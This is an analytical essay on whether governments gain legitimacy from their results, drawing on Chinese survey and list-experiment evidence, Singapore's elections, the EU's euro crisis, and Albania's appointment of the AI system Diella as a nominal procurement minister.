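Chinese cities share a ruling party and a system of censorship but differ considerably in the services they provide. Dickson, Landry and colleagues (2016), in *Public Goods and Regime Support in Urban China*, used those differences to test whether better governance increases support for a regime even without elections. They concluded that better governance does increase support, more for local government than for the centre. The Harvard surveys, as reported in Axios' *Confidence in government is rising in China, surveys show* (2020), found a similar pattern. Confidence in local officials rose dramatically between 2003 and 2016, and people were more satisfied with government in areas with a better environment, public services and transport.

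Comparing places cannot fully establish that the services caused the support. A city with good buses is probably richer too, and its residents may have been easier to please before the buses arrived. Birney cites more convincing evidence from a change over time. When the government spent heavily to counter the financial crisis of the late 2000s, trust in local leaders rose, although corruption also rose and cancelled some of the gain.

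Local officials benefit most, which is a little awkward for the Party because its claim to rule rests on the regime as a whole. This may be partly because support for the central government has little room to grow. If nine people in ten already say they support it, better buses cannot add many more. Residents also see the work of local officials every day, whereas the central government gets credit mainly for policies that people associate with it. Birney found that people who had come across information about health insurance, which the central government was then extending across the country, trusted national leaders more.

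Economic growth may matter less to performance-based support than the usual explanation implies. Eaton and Hasmath cite a nationwide survey in which people gave more weight to public security, safety and legal order than to economic growth when judging whether the government deserved trust.

### Corruption, local elections and the willingness to protest

Birney asked whether Chinese citizens also care about how officials govern. She used a 2012 survey in which 2,300 people in 80 places rated their trust in neighbourhood, provincial and national leaders on a four-step scale, which she scored from 0 to 3. Average trust rose with the level of government, from 1.64 for neighbourhood leaders to 2.13 for provincial leaders and 2.46 for national leaders.

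Earlier researchers had asked people whether they thought the government was clean or open. A cheerful respondent will praise both the procedures and the leaders, so the two answers can match even if neither affects the other. Birney relied on people's experiences instead. She counted people as exposed to corruption if they, their family or their close friends had encountered it in the previous three years, or if they knew of it among local township leaders. By this measure, 23% had been exposed. To measure how open local elections were, she used the share of residents in each place who said they could help nominate candidates, which ranged from zero to 65%.

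Her model predicts trust in neighbourhood leaders halfway between "not much" and "relatively" trusting in places where nobody could take part in nominations, and above "relatively" in the most open places. Exposure to corruption lowered trust in neighbourhood leaders by roughly a third of a point, and trust in provincial leaders by about half as much, although few people ever deal with a provincial official. Neither corruption nor open elections had a reliable effect on trust in national leaders.

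Local leaders may allow open elections only where people already trust them. Birney checked this using the year in which each province held its fifth round of village elections. Provinces that began early had more time to build competent election offices, so their elections tend to be more open, and she argues that this history should not affect today's trust in any other way. Open elections were still associated with higher trust in neighbourhood leaders. Her argument would fail if the early provinces differed in some other way that affects trust today, which is hard to rule out.

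She also asked people whether they would sign a petition, join a peaceful demonstration or take a complaint in person to a government petitions office. Half were willing to do at least one of these. Corruption and hardship (a lack of food, medical care or cash income) each made people willing to take more of these actions, by similar amounts. The official growth rate of a person's county, which ranged from 7% to 30%, had no consistent link with trust in leaders or willingness to protest.

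Poor performance adds to discontent through hardship in a person's own household. Corruption adds to it too, but it is debatable whether corruption is a failure of procedure, since a villager who has to bribe a clerk has also received bad service. The findings on elections are better evidence that procedure matters, though they concern only the lowest level of government.

All of this depends on respondents answering frankly. Another adult was in the room for 40% of the interviews, and in two of Birney's three models, respondents who were not alone with the interviewer said they were slightly less willing to protest.

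### How a list experiment works

A list experiment lets people express a sensitive opinion without revealing it to the interviewer. For example, researchers might use one to estimate how many of 1,000 people support the government.

1. They split the 1,000 people at random into two groups of 500.
2. People in the first group read three harmless statements, such as "I consider myself a sports fan". Each person reports how many she agrees with, but not which ones. The answers add up to 750, an average of 1.5.
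3. People in the second group read the same three statements and a fourth, "I support the government". Their answers add up to 1,100, an average of 2.2.
4. Because chance decided who went into which group, the second group should also agree with about 750 harmless statements. The remaining 350 agreements come from the fourth statement, and 350 out of 500 is 70%.
5. The researchers also ask the question directly. If 92% then say that they support the government, direct answers overstate support by 22 percentage points.

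A respondent in the second group who answers "two" hasn't revealed what she thinks of the government, but this privacy makes the estimate less precise. If individual answers typically vary by about 0.8 of a statement, the 70% estimate has a margin of error of about ten points either way, roughly four times the margin for the direct question put to 500 people.

The secrecy also fails for a woman who agrees with none of the four statements, because her answer of "zero" reveals that she does not support the government. Researchers therefore choose harmless statements that rarely go together, so that almost everybody agrees with one or two of them. They also prefer statements that nobody could check. An official could find out whether someone attends a match every week, but not whether she considers herself a fan.

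Careless answers pull the estimate toward 50%. People who pick a number at random will average 1.5 on a list of three items and 2 on a list of four. The difference is 0.5, so they look like a group in which half support the government, whatever they believe. If a fifth of respondents answered at random and 90% of the rest were supporters, the estimate would be 82%.

### How much of the support is real

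Direct surveys in China regularly find that around 90% of people support the Party or trust the central government. Three political scientists at the University of Southern California got the lowest estimates from list experiments, using two online surveys in June and November 2020. Each survey had about 2,000 respondents, matched to the census by age, gender, income and province.

In June, when asked directly, 94% of respondents said they supported Xi Jinping's leadership, 91% said the government worked for the people and 86% said China's system of government was best. In the list versions, the figures were between 65% and 70% for Xi, about 65% for the government and just over 50% for the system. The November results were very similar.

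When asked directly, 64% of respondents said they would not protest against the government. Of these, 92% said this was because they supported its policies, and only 8%, or about 5% of everyone in the survey, said they were afraid. In the list version, nearly 40% of all respondents agreed that fear kept them from protesting.

Bruce Dickson, the political scientist who led the study of public goods, told The Diplomat in 2016 that people's fear of retaliation for criticising leaders was only weakly correlated with their support for the regime, at least so far. If fear inflated reported support, we would expect fearful people to report more of it. But he measured fear by asking about it, and people who are afraid to criticise the government may be just as afraid to admit it.

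The California researchers call their range of 50% to 70% an upper bound because they suspect that some people still hid their views, thinking the state might be watching an online survey. As a sign of this, they note that support was lowest on the question that implicated the leadership least directly, but this could also be because more people like Xi than like the system. Careless answers could also have pushed the estimates down towards 50%, but they cannot account for most of the gap. To bring 94% down to 68% by carelessness alone, more than half of the respondents would have had to answer at random, and the results barely changed when the researchers left out inattentive people.

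Other list experiments estimate the overstatement at between 4 and 28 points. Wenfang Tang found the smallest gap in a national face-to-face survey in 2012 and 2013. Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, found gaps of 16 to 22 points on four questions about the regime in an online survey, and a later version of their work found a 25-point gap for confidence in the central government. Li, Shi and Zhu's *The face of internet recruitment* (2018) found the largest gap, 28 points for trust in national leaders, among respondents recruited through online crowdsourcing platforms. Another online survey, from spring 2018, found gaps between these extremes that varied by question.

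| Survey | Question | Direct answer | List estimate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13, face to face | Trust in central government | 92% | 88% | 4 |
| 2018, online | Trust in central government | 90.4% | 76.7% | 13.7 |
| 2018, online | Trust in local government | 72.3% | 67.0% | 5.3 |
| 2018, online | Support for ending the president's term limit | 59.6% | 37.0% | 22.6 |
| June 2020, online | Support for Xi Jinping | 94% | 65–70% | 24–29 |
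| June 2020, online | China's system of government is best | 86% | just over 50% | about 35 |

Online and face-to-face surveys gave different results partly because they reached different people. Online panels in China are younger, richer, more urban and better educated than the population, and Robinson and Tannenberg found that the wealthy, the urban and the young censored themselves most. Sampling cannot be the whole explanation, because the 2020 surveys matched the census on age and income and still found a large gap.

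Interviewers have also reported that some respondents count the statements on their fingers, which shows what they think. Critics of Tang's experiment add that officials could have checked some of his harmless statements, and that many people agreed with all or none of them. A respondent who doubts that the list protects her will answer as she would a direct question, which shrinks the measured gap. People may also have become more cautious between the 2012 and 2020 surveys. Tang's 4 points therefore look too low for China today. The 28 points may be about right for users of crowdsourcing platforms and too high for everybody else.

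Another way to look for hidden opinions is to count how often people decline to answer survey questions. Shen and Truex's *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2021) compared how often people in many countries skipped questions about their regime. In many authoritarian states, people skipped these questions no more often than people in democracies did, which suggests that most were not hiding hatred of their rulers. But people censored themselves more in regimes where nobody can compete for the top office, such as China.

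A majority of Chinese respondents supported the government on nearly every question about trust or leadership, even when they could answer in secret. This supports the claim that people accept the Party, though the share who do is perhaps two-thirds, not nine-tenths. It is less clear that they accept it because of its performance. In the 2018 survey, people with high incomes overstated their trust in the government and people with low incomes did not, possibly because richer people have more to lose. Some of the link between prosperity and support in direct surveys may therefore exist because richer people answer more cautiously.

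Political culture may also explain some of this support. *In Government We Trust* cites Tang's comparison of mainland China with Taiwan, a democracy that shares its language and much of its traditional culture. Mainlanders expressed more trust in their institutions and leaders than Taiwanese did, so shared traditions cannot explain the difference. Fear might explain it, as might the habit in democracies of criticising whoever is in office.

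### Slower growth and the test of diffuse support

China's economy grew by more than 10% in 2010 and, on official figures, by about 5% in both 2024 and 2025. A property slump that began in 2021 has reduced the value of homes, where many families keep most of their savings. Specific support rises and falls with results, so if the Party had only that kind, its support should have fallen by now. If it also had diffuse support, people would complain but still regard it as the proper government.

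Public behaviour since the slowdown is consistent with either. The Party has not faced a sustained national challenge, but around 40% of people say in secret that fear keeps them from protesting, so the lack of a challenge is poor evidence of loyalty. In the largest test, which concerned the pandemic more than growth, people in several cities demonstrated against lockdowns in November 2022, and some in Shanghai called for Xi to step down. The government lifted most of the restrictions within weeks, as if it thought its support depended on results.

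Direct polls would probably miss a decline. In 2020, direct answers put support at about 90%, while list experiments put it between 50% and 70%, so direct answers could easily stay at 90% while real support fell ten points. The latest list experiment described here dates from November 2020, before the property slump, but earlier ones hint at how slower growth might affect support. Between Tang's survey and the 2018 survey, annual growth fell from about 8% to under 7%. Direct trust in the central government hardly moved, but the list estimate fell from 88% to 76.7%. The 2018 researchers thought real trust might have declined somewhat, though they accepted that switching from face-to-face interviews to an online survey could explain part of the drop.

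Birney found that a county's growth rate did not reliably affect residents' trust in leaders, so slower national growth may not matter much in itself. Hardship, however, did make people more willing to protest. Slower growth would therefore probably reduce support for the Party most where it leaves people without an income or medical care, and welfare spending could limit the loss.

Birney also found signs of something closer to diffuse support. She scored people on three questions about respect for tradition, parents and obedience, none of which mentioned politics. Predicted trust in national leaders rose from 2.27 out of 3 at the bottom of that scale to 2.88 at the top. Respect for parents does not depend on last year's economy, so trust based on it could outlast a recession. But younger people trusted leaders at every level less, even when Birney compared people with similar education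 and values, and they were readier to protest. Eaton and Hasmath found a similar pattern in a telephone survey of 1,025 people in six cities in 2015 and 2016. Younger respondents were more doubtful about the state's role in the economy and more critical of its performance. A single survey cannot show whether these people will become more trusting as they age. If they do not, the Party will depend more on results when growth is hardest to achieve.

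The best evidence for diffuse support in China is that people who encountered corruption lost trust in their neighbourhood and provincial leaders but apparently not in Beijing. This would make sense if they were attached to the regime and blamed particular officials for its failures. But the evidence is ambiguous, because the 2018 survey found that people overstated their trust in the central government more than twice as much as their trust in local government. They may have been more loyal to the centre, more afraid of it, or both.

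### Singapore, where the governing party can lose votes

In Singapore, the People's Action Party (PAP) also asks people to judge it by its record, but it has to win elections. It has governed since 1959 and won every general election since then, while the city has gone from a poor port to one of the richest places in the world. Voting is compulsory and the ballot is secret, so elections measure discontent in a way that Chinese surveys cannot.

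| Election | PAP share of votes | PAP seats | Main circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 60.1% | 81 of 87 | Anger over housing costs, crowded trains and immigration |
| 2015 | 69.9% | 83 of 89 | Fiftieth anniversary of independence, death of Lee Kuan Yew |
| 2020 | 61.2% | 83 of 93 | Pandemic and recession |
| 2025 | 65.6% | 87 of 97 | New prime minister, American tariffs |

The 2011 election is evidence against a simple link between growth and support. Singapore's economy had grown by more than 14% in 2010, its fastest year since independence, yet the PAP received its lowest share of the vote since independence. Many voters felt that the growth had made their lives harder, because the foreign workers who helped to produce it also competed with them for flats and seats on trains. During the campaign the prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong, apologised for the government's mistakes. After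 the election, the government built public housing faster, tightened the rules on foreign workers and cut ministers' pay.

The party recovered nearly ten points in 2015. The new policies probably helped, but so did the anniversary and the national mourning for Lee Kuan Yew, the country's first prime minister, who died that March. It is hard to tell how much of the recovery was a reward for better results and how much was affection for Lee.

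The next two elections both took place during a crisis. In July 2020, in a deep recession, the PAP lost almost nine points, although many observers had expected voters to stay with an experienced government. The opposition Workers' Party won ten seats, more than any opposition party had held since independence. Worries about jobs counted against the government, as did its failure to prevent large Covid-19 outbreaks in crowded migrant worker dormitories. In May 2025, a month after the United States announced tariffs on almost all of its trading partners, the PAP gained more than four points under Lawrence Wong, who had become prime minister a year earlier. Voters were unhappy about the cost of living, but the government had handed out vouchers to ease it, and Wong argued that a small trading country needed an experienced team. The Workers' Party kept its ten seats. Voters may rally to the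 government when a threat comes from abroad and judge it more harshly when they can see its own mistakes, though two elections are not much evidence.

Vote shares are an imperfect measure of how far Singaporeans accept PAP rule. The party has long benefited from friendly newspapers, defamation suits against its opponents and an electoral system in which most seats are in large districts where the winning team takes every seat. In 2011 it won 93% of the seats with 60.1% of the vote. Some people vote for the PAP because they cannot imagine anyone else in office, while others want it to win but vote against it to make it more careful.

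Elections nevertheless change how bad results affect the government. A Singaporean who is angry about the price of a flat can vote against the PAP without turning against the system, and the PAP learns from the count how many people feel the same way. A Chinese citizen with the same complaint can keep quiet, or can petition or protest, which the Communist Party treats as threats to stability. Scharpf's argument that elections also protect good results, by making office-holders afraid of voters, fits what the PAP did after 2011. The PAP has never lost power, however, so it is not yet known whether Singaporeans would remain as loyal to their institutions under a different party with a worse record.

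## The European Union: authority justified by results, and what the euro crisis did to it

Singaporeans can vote out their government, though they never have, but no election decides who governs the European Union as a whole. The Union is a group of 27 countries that each elect their own government but make many of their laws together, and 21 of them share a currency, the euro. Because there is no such election, the Union's defenders have justified its authority largely by results, such as peace, open markets and stable prices. The euro crisis, which began in 2010, tested that justification harder than anything before it.

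### Why the Union leaned on results

Several bodies share power in the Union. National governments nominate the members of the European Commission, which proposes laws and checks that countries obey them. National ministers vote on the proposals in the Council, and in most areas the directly elected European Parliament must also agree. The Court of Justice interprets the treaties that founded the Union, and the European Central Bank sets interest rates for the euro countries.

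Elections to the European Parliament give the Union only weak input legitimacy. Turnout fell at every election from 1979 to 2014, and since then only about half of voters have taken part. In *Legitimacy Intermediation in the Multilevel European Polity*, Scharpf (2012) argues that the deeper problem is the lack of shared news media and of Europe-wide parties that compete over European choices. Without them, voters in different countries cannot respond together to what the Union does, and no officeholder has to fear a Europe-wide defeat. He doubts that a stronger Parliament would solve this, because Europeans' sense of community is too weak to support majority rule.

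Scholars argued for years about Europe's "democratic deficit" without settling much, partly because they were applying different standards. Scharpf traces these standards to two traditions. Liberals want government to protect individual rights and hear every affected interest. The Union does well by this standard, because its court enforces rights against governments and many bodies can block a law, which makes it hard for a majority to tyrannise anyone. Republicans, in the philosophical sense, want citizens to govern themselves as a community and be able to remove their rulers. Scharpf thinks the Union fails almost completely by that standard.

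This caused little trouble while European laws rarely hurt anybody badly. In his earlier essay on problem-solving in the Union, Scharpf described an informal rule under which each minister's negotiators gave way on points that mattered little at home and could hold out on those that would cause an outcry. Laws that survived such bargaining seldom offended voters in any country, so they needed little justification. But the Union could do almost nothing where countries' interests clashed, as they do over taxes on company profits.

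The Court and the Central Bank are different because they can act without the governments' consent. Voters have no say in their decisions, even indirectly, so Scharpf thinks their authority can only be justified by an output argument that the common good is safer with unelected officials. That argument is old and widely accepted for courts that protect civil rights, since democracy depends on those rights. It is more recent for central banks, and he credits it to the rise of monetarist economics, which holds that a country will grow steadily if an independent bank keeps prices stable and the government avoids large deficits.

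### How elected governments lend the Union their legitimacy

Open resistance to European policies was very rare before the crisis, even though some of those policies had greatly changed national economies. Scharpf explains this by legitimacy intermediation, in which elected national governments lend their own legitimacy to European rules by carrying them out and answering for them.

Suppose a European law requires farmers to keep cattle out of rivers. Each country writes the requirement into its own law, and a national inspector tells farmers about it. If a farmer refuses to build a fence, a national court fines her. She may not know that the rule came from the EU, and she obeys it for the same reasons she obeys her country's other laws. If she is angry enough, she can vote against the government that enforced it. Ministers may say the EU forced them to act, but Scharpf points out that voters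 can still blame them, even if that is unfair.

Scharpf calls the Union a "government of governments". It demands obedience from national governments, which demand it from their citizens. Citizens judge their governments at elections and so indirectly support the Union. German federalism looks similar, because the German states carry out federal laws, but German voters know to blame the federal government and can vote it out. Europeans cannot vote out the Union, so national politicians have to take the blame.

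National governments can honestly defend European laws to their voters if they have good reasons to offer. One is that countries joined voluntarily to deal with problems that none could handle alone, and that each would be tempted to cheat if the others let it. This intermediation has limits, because a European law stays in force unless the Commission proposes a change and enough governments agree, so a newly elected government may have to defend rules that it and its voters dislike. Governments also cannot lend legitimacy to decisions in which they took no part, such as those of the European Central Bank.

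### The case that the Union's powers are narrow

The American political scientist Andrew Moravcsik has long thought that worries about the democratic deficit are overdone. *On Democracy and "Public Interest" in the European Union*, which he wrote with the philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni before the crisis, gives two reasons. First, the Union has very little power of its own to tax, spend or coerce. National governments keep control of welfare, education and defence, and most European action needs the agreement of all or a large majority of them. Elected politicians also choose the ministers and commissioners. Second, every advanced democracy hands some decisions to unelected bodies, such as constitutional courts, central banks and prosecutors, so the Union is not undemocratic merely because it does so too.

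Moravcsik and Sangiovanni credit Scharpf with both points but disagree with him about whether the Union's results were good. He had argued that the Union was effective at striking down national rules that hindered trade but poor at agreeing on common protections to replace them, so integration gradually weakened welfare states. They reply that this is a bias only if the public interest lies in more protection and not in freer markets. Scharpf's standard was that a state should at least prevent mass unemployment and extreme poverty and share burdens fairly. Few people would disagree with this, but it doesn't settle how much growth a country should give up for a fairer distribution.

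They are right that an output argument needs a standard for good results, and that Scharpf's was too general to decide hard cases. Their other point, about narrow powers, fitted the Union fairly well when its work was regulating trade and product safety. After 2010, however, European officials and creditor governments were setting terms for welfare cuts and labour law in several countries. A defender could still say that elected governments controlled the process through the Council, but for Greek or Portuguese citizens these were mostly other countries' governments.

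### How the crisis brought European decisions into the open

The European Central Bank sets one interest rate for all the countries that use the euro. In the 1990s, economists, mostly American, had warned that a single rate could not suit such different economies. The euro's supporters expected a shared currency to make the economies more alike. Scharpf argues that it made them less alike, and some invented figures illustrate how that could happen.

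Suppose everyone can borrow at 3%, and prices rise by 1% a year in Germany and 4% in Spain. A German borrows €100 to buy something whose value rises with other prices. A year later she owes €103 and owns something worth €101. A Spaniard who does the same owes €103 and owns something worth €104. Spaniards therefore borrow and build more, which pushes their prices up faster and makes borrowing even more attractive. Germans borrow less, and their economy slows further. A Spanish central bank would have raised its rate and a German one would have cut it, but both countries had given up the power to set their own rates.

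Scharpf explains the crisis roughly as follows. Germany went through a long slump between 2001 and 2005, while cheap credit fed booms in Greece, Ireland, Portugal, Spain and Italy, some of them in property. When the American bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008 and lenders everywhere pulled back, these five countries suffered most because they depended on foreign money. Unemployment rose steeply, and governments borrowed to cover their budget shortfalls. Investors then began to doubt that the governments could repay and charged them more interest, which made repayment harder.

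Greece came close to default early in 2010. Other governments feared for the French and German banks that had lent to it and for the other indebted countries, so by May they had agreed to lend, despite a treaty clause against bailing one another out. Because their taxpayers stood behind the loans, they insisted on conditions, including deep budget cuts, public-sector layoffs and higher taxes on consumption. The European Commission, the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund, known as the Troika, supervised the borrowers. The cuts reduced demand in economies that were already shrinking, and tax revenue fell again.

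European control then spread beyond the borrowers. Under rules adopted in 2011, the Commission monitors a scoreboard of indicators for each country, such as house prices, private debt and unemployment. If a country crosses a threshold, the Commission can investigate and recommend remedies. A euro country that ignores them faces penalties, which take effect unless a large majority of governments votes to stop them. No government directly controls house prices, and the rules do not specify what a government should do about them, so the Commission has wide discretion over matters that the treaties leave to member states.

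Legitimacy intermediation had worked because citizens saw only their own government, but now they could see foreign politicians and European officials setting the terms. In May 2011, every Portuguese party with a chance of governing had to promise to carry out the loan conditions, whoever won the coming election. Greeks could vote out their own prime minister, but not the German chancellor or the president of the European Central Bank. The Greek referendum of July 2015 supports Scharpf's point. Although 61% of voters rejected the creditors' terms, their government accepted a similar programme about a week later.

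Voters in the creditor countries also lost some control. Their parliaments had to approve ever larger guarantees, presented as finished deals that were too risky to reject. Scharpf made a partial exception for Germany and Finland, whose governments had shaped the agreements or won special terms.

### Why results and consent failed together

The Central Bank's authority had rested on its results alone, so when the results turned bad, its defenders had no record of consent to point to. Yet Scharpf stresses that the Bank did what its mandate required, and that governments had agreed on the mandate unanimously and had it ratified by parliaments or referendums after much public debate. He blames the economic theory behind the design. This is worse for output legitimacy than an incompetent official would be, because a new president could not have fixed the arrangement that people were being asked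 to trust.

European leaders mostly blamed national overspending instead. That explanation partly fits Greece, but Ireland and Spain had cut their public debt far below the treaty limit before the crisis and still needed rescuing. By 2012 the rescue policies had been failing for two years, and even supporters of the reforms expected a long and difficult recovery.

Scharpf thinks the governments could not have supplied the missing consent by voting in the Council. German voters can authorise their government to accept a rule that binds Germany and everybody else, but they have no right to authorise it to impose special sacrifices on Greeks, and a country facing a penalty has no vote on it. Ratification by every national parliament would not have helped, since most of those parliaments answer to peoples other than the one making the sacrifices. National governments could not make the measures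 legitimate either, because they had lost the freedom to choose them. The quarrel between creditors and debtors was also damaging the sense of community that European majority rule would have needed.

Scharpf finished this account in July 2012. Later that month the Central Bank's president, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, and the Bank then offered to buy the bonds of governments in difficulty, on conditions. Borrowing costs fell, and no country has left the euro. Scharpf's verdict on results therefore came too early to be final, but his verdict on consent holds up better, because Portuguese voters would have had no more say over a successful rescue.

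### Whether the fault lay in the process

Scharpf had made a proposal he called somewhat cynical. If the Union could not gain legitimacy, it could make its decisions less conspicuous so that it needed less. For example, with direct credit from the Central Bank, creditor governments would not have to ask their taxpayers for guarantees and could relax their conditions. Something like this did happen, and Schmidt thinks the way it happened caused further harm.

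Schmidt (2019), in *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?*, describes how leaders first responded to the crisis by tightening numerical rules on debts and deficits. As the results got worse, European officials began to apply the rules more flexibly without admitting it, and sometimes while denying it, which she calls reinterpreting the rules "by stealth". They hid the change because opponents might otherwise go to court, as happened over the bond-buying programme, and bargains between governments might collapse. The looser policy worked better, but officials who denied having changed course could hardly take credit for it. They looked as if they were clinging to rules that did not work, and politicians on the extremes could claim to be the only ones telling the truth.

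Some of the secrecy was easier to defend than the rest. Schmidt borrows a distinction between officials who conceal things to contain a crisis and officials who exploit one. She puts the European Central Bank in the first group for its cautious steps towards backing governments. Her example of exploitation is the Eurogroup, the meeting of euro-area finance ministers. Its closed talks on Greece let creditor ministers extract more than they could have if they had been forced to state their positions publicly, and because it was an informal body, it was accountable to nobody.

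Schmidt thinks better procedures would not have been enough, because an open and accountable process cannot make up for bad results or for citizens' lack of a say. A bad process, however, can undermine both good results and citizens' participation. In 1999, for example, the whole Commission resigned over charges of nepotism and abusive contracting, and the scandal obscured the Commission's achievements. She concludes that the Union has probably fallen short on input, output and throughput since the crisis.

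Unlike Scharpf's, her account explains how policy could improve without the public giving much credit for it. She also says that perceptions improved after 2014, when a new Commission admitted to its flexibility and set out rules for it, though she offers no survey evidence for this. But openness would not have given Greeks a choice, and Scharpf's diagnosis captures that problem better than hers.

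### Whether recovery restored trust

The Commission's regular Eurobarometer surveys ask people in every member state whether they tend to trust the Union.

| Survey | Trust the European Union | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2007 | 57% | Before the financial crisis |
| Spring 2011 | 41% | Rescue loans for Greece, Ireland and Portugal |
| Spring 2012 | 31% | Deep recession in southern Europe |
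| Spring 2025 | 52% | Low unemployment, war in Ukraine |
| Autumn 2025 | 48% | Trade dispute with the United States |
| Spring 2026 | 51% | War in the Middle East, rising energy prices |

Trust in the Union almost halved in five years and has since recovered most of the loss. The spring 2007 figure was unusually high, so the current 51% is close to what was normal before the crisis. Trust in the Commission returned to its 2007 record of 52% in 2025 and now stands at 51%, according to the European Commission's *Standard Eurobarometer 105* (2026). Part of the rise in trust in the Union may only reflect Britain's departure in 2020, because British respondents had been among the least trusting.

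The Commission pays for these surveys, which gives some readers reason to doubt them, but other pollsters have found a similar trend. The Pew Research Center (2026) reports that people in many European countries view the Union more favourably than they did in 2016, the year Britain voted to leave.

If better results restored trust, the countries that recovered should now trust the Union more than those that did not. The countries the crisis hit hardest fit this fairly well. *Public opinion and the EU in the age of Trump's decrees* (Debomy, 2026) reports that more than 80% of people in Ireland and Portugal now call membership a good thing, after a sharp rise since the crisis. Trust in the Union is higher in Portugal, at 79%, than in any other member state. In Greece, where 85% of people still describe the national economy as bad, only 36% trust the Union and 34% call membership a good thing,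 although Greeks had long been among its strongest supporters. Their distrust might come from lasting memories of the crisis or from the current economy, and the survey cannot separate the two.

Elsewhere the link between trust and the economy is looser. In Finland, 77% think their national economy is in a bad state, yet trust in the Union is among the highest of any country. Most Slovenians think their economy is doing well and that membership has benefited them, but 54% distrust the Union. Over the winter of 2025–26, the share of Europeans who expected the European economy to get worse rose by ten points, but trust in the Union rose by three points.

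Debomy attributes much of the Union's recent support to outside threats, including Russia's war and Donald Trump's policies, which have made the Union look like a source of protection. In 2026, 73% of people called it a place of stability in a troubled world. Only 32% thought things in the Union were moving in the right direction, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people support it for performing well. Protection is also a result, but the Union can get credit for it fairly easily when the danger comes from outside.

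Satisfaction with European democracy has also risen. Europe Direct's *EU-wide survey* (2026) reports a European Parliament poll in which 59% of people were satisfied with how democracy works in the Union, matching the 2022 record. Citizens have gained hardly any new power over the Union since the crisis, so their opinion of its democracy seems to depend partly on how well the Union serves them.

The Greek answers may also reflect diffuse support, which is more durable than satisfaction. Debomy notes that Greeks are among the Europeans who most want the Union to take more decisions, and he reads their gloom as disappointed hope more than rejection. Alternatively, Greeks may see the Union as the better of two poor options, since only 21% of them trust their own government.

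### Who can change a central bank's mandate

An independent central bank is the most familiar example of a body that holds authority for its results. Politicians facing an election are tempted to cut interest rates and leave the resulting inflation to their successors. Legislatures therefore set the bank a goal, usually low inflation, and let it choose how to meet it. Anyone can check the result by looking at food prices. The legislature keeps final authority, as it does over other expert bodies, and can change the goal with an ordinary law.

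Moravcsik and Sangiovanni count central banking among the ordinary cases of delegation, but Scharpf calls the comparison between the European Central Bank and national banks misleading. The Bank's mandate is part of a treaty. Changing it, for example to give jobs the same weight as prices, requires all 27 governments to agree and every country to ratify the change in parliament or by referendum. Scharpf judged the Bank more insulated from elected politicians than any national central bank had ever been, including Germany's famously independent Bundesbank.

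Governments can change the treaties, and during the crisis they added a short clause that allowed a permanent rescue fund. But the clause took more than two years to come into force and did not change the Bank's mandate. The Bank appears before the European Parliament to explain its decisions, though Schmidt notes that the Bank has no duty to act on what the members say.

When the Bank's policy had to change in 2012, the Bank therefore changed it alone, by interpreting its own powers more broadly. Judges later ruled that it had stayed within those powers. Its independence probably helped, because 27 parliaments could not have acted as fast. But no elected body could have ordered the Bank to act if it had refused.

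Few Europeans seem troubled by this now. Support for the single currency is 74% across the Union, the highest since euro notes and coins appeared in 2002, and 82% in the countries that use it. Approval of the euro is not quite approval of the Bank, and people have little reason to think about who controls a mandate while its results suit them. They would want to change the mandate after a failure like that of 2010, but agreement would be hardest to reach then, because any country doing well under the existing policy could veto the change.

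## Albania's AI minister: authority claimed before any results

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella ("sun" in Albanian) as a minister responsible for public procurement, the state's purchases of everything from roads to software. Until then, Diella had been an assistant on a government website. The government was asking people to trust a new authority that had no record in its job, whereas the European Central Bank, before the euro crisis, had a mandate that every member state had ratified and a record of stable prices.

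Albania has about 2.3 million people and hopes to join the European Union by 2030. According to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa*, fighting corruption is one of the Union's main demands. Procurement is an obvious place to start because procurement officials decide which companies receive public money.

### From website assistant to minister

Diella started in January 2025 on e-Albania, the portal where Albanians apply for hundreds of public services. Semini (2025) reports in *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* that the government created it with Microsoft. It appeared as a woman in traditional dress and helped people find services and obtain documents. Java News reports in *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim* that by September the government had counted 972,000 interactions and 36,000 documents with Diella's digital seal.

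Rama presented his new cabinet, which included Diella, on 11 September. He promised that public tenders, the competitions in which firms bid for state contracts, would be "100% incorruptible". But the president's decrees appointing the government did not list Diella among the ministers, and they gave Rama himself responsibility for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). Albania's constitution requires every member of the cabinet to be a natural person, who can deliberate, vote and answer for decisions.

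On 18 September Rama showed a three-minute video of the avatar addressing lawmakers during a parliamentary debate. The opposition, which disputed the result of that May's election, banged on the desks, and the speaker ended the session after 25 minutes. Opposition members then boycotted the vote on the government's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament.

The script's request that lawmakers judge Diella "not by my origin, but by my function" is an appeal to output legitimacy. The script also described Diella as "constitutional", a claim to legality in Weber's sense, and as having no personal ambition or interests. Scharpf would probably have found this last claim the most relevant, because it gives a reason to trust the arrangement before there are any results. But people could not examine the arrangement. A month later, DW reported that the government had given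 no details of Diella's training data, code or the people who supervised it.

El País quotes Rama as saying that the government was delegating only the rapid processing of data to Diella, not final decisions. This is hard to reconcile with his promise of honest tenders, because a corrupt official who makes the final decision can still make a corrupt one, whatever the software advises.

### What the government has assigned to AI

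Diella's work changed little in its first months as a minister. Besmir Semanaj, an Albanian IT specialist, told DW in October 2025 that it was "just a chatbot". *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Semanaj still saw no public evidence that Diella was an autonomous decision-maker. That month, the project won a government innovation award at a summit in Dubai, chosen from more than 1,500 entries.

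Its work on the portal did grow. *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* transcribes a November 2026 video message in which the avatar reported a total of over 3 million interactions and 160,000 documents. A new version that lets people ask for services in ordinary language was handling about 20,000 interactions a day. These are the government's own counts of use, and they do not measure how often people got the right document or how much time they saved. The message described procurement as a task still ahead.

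The government has given conflicting dates for when that task would begin. In the Media and Information Agency's official 2026 notice, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, aimed to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year, which would be 2027. But according to the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (7 October 2026), she said its use would begin "within the autumn". The headline may have left out the word "next". The later date is also more plausible because in mid-November Rama said the government was only then ready to start building its new electronic procurement system.

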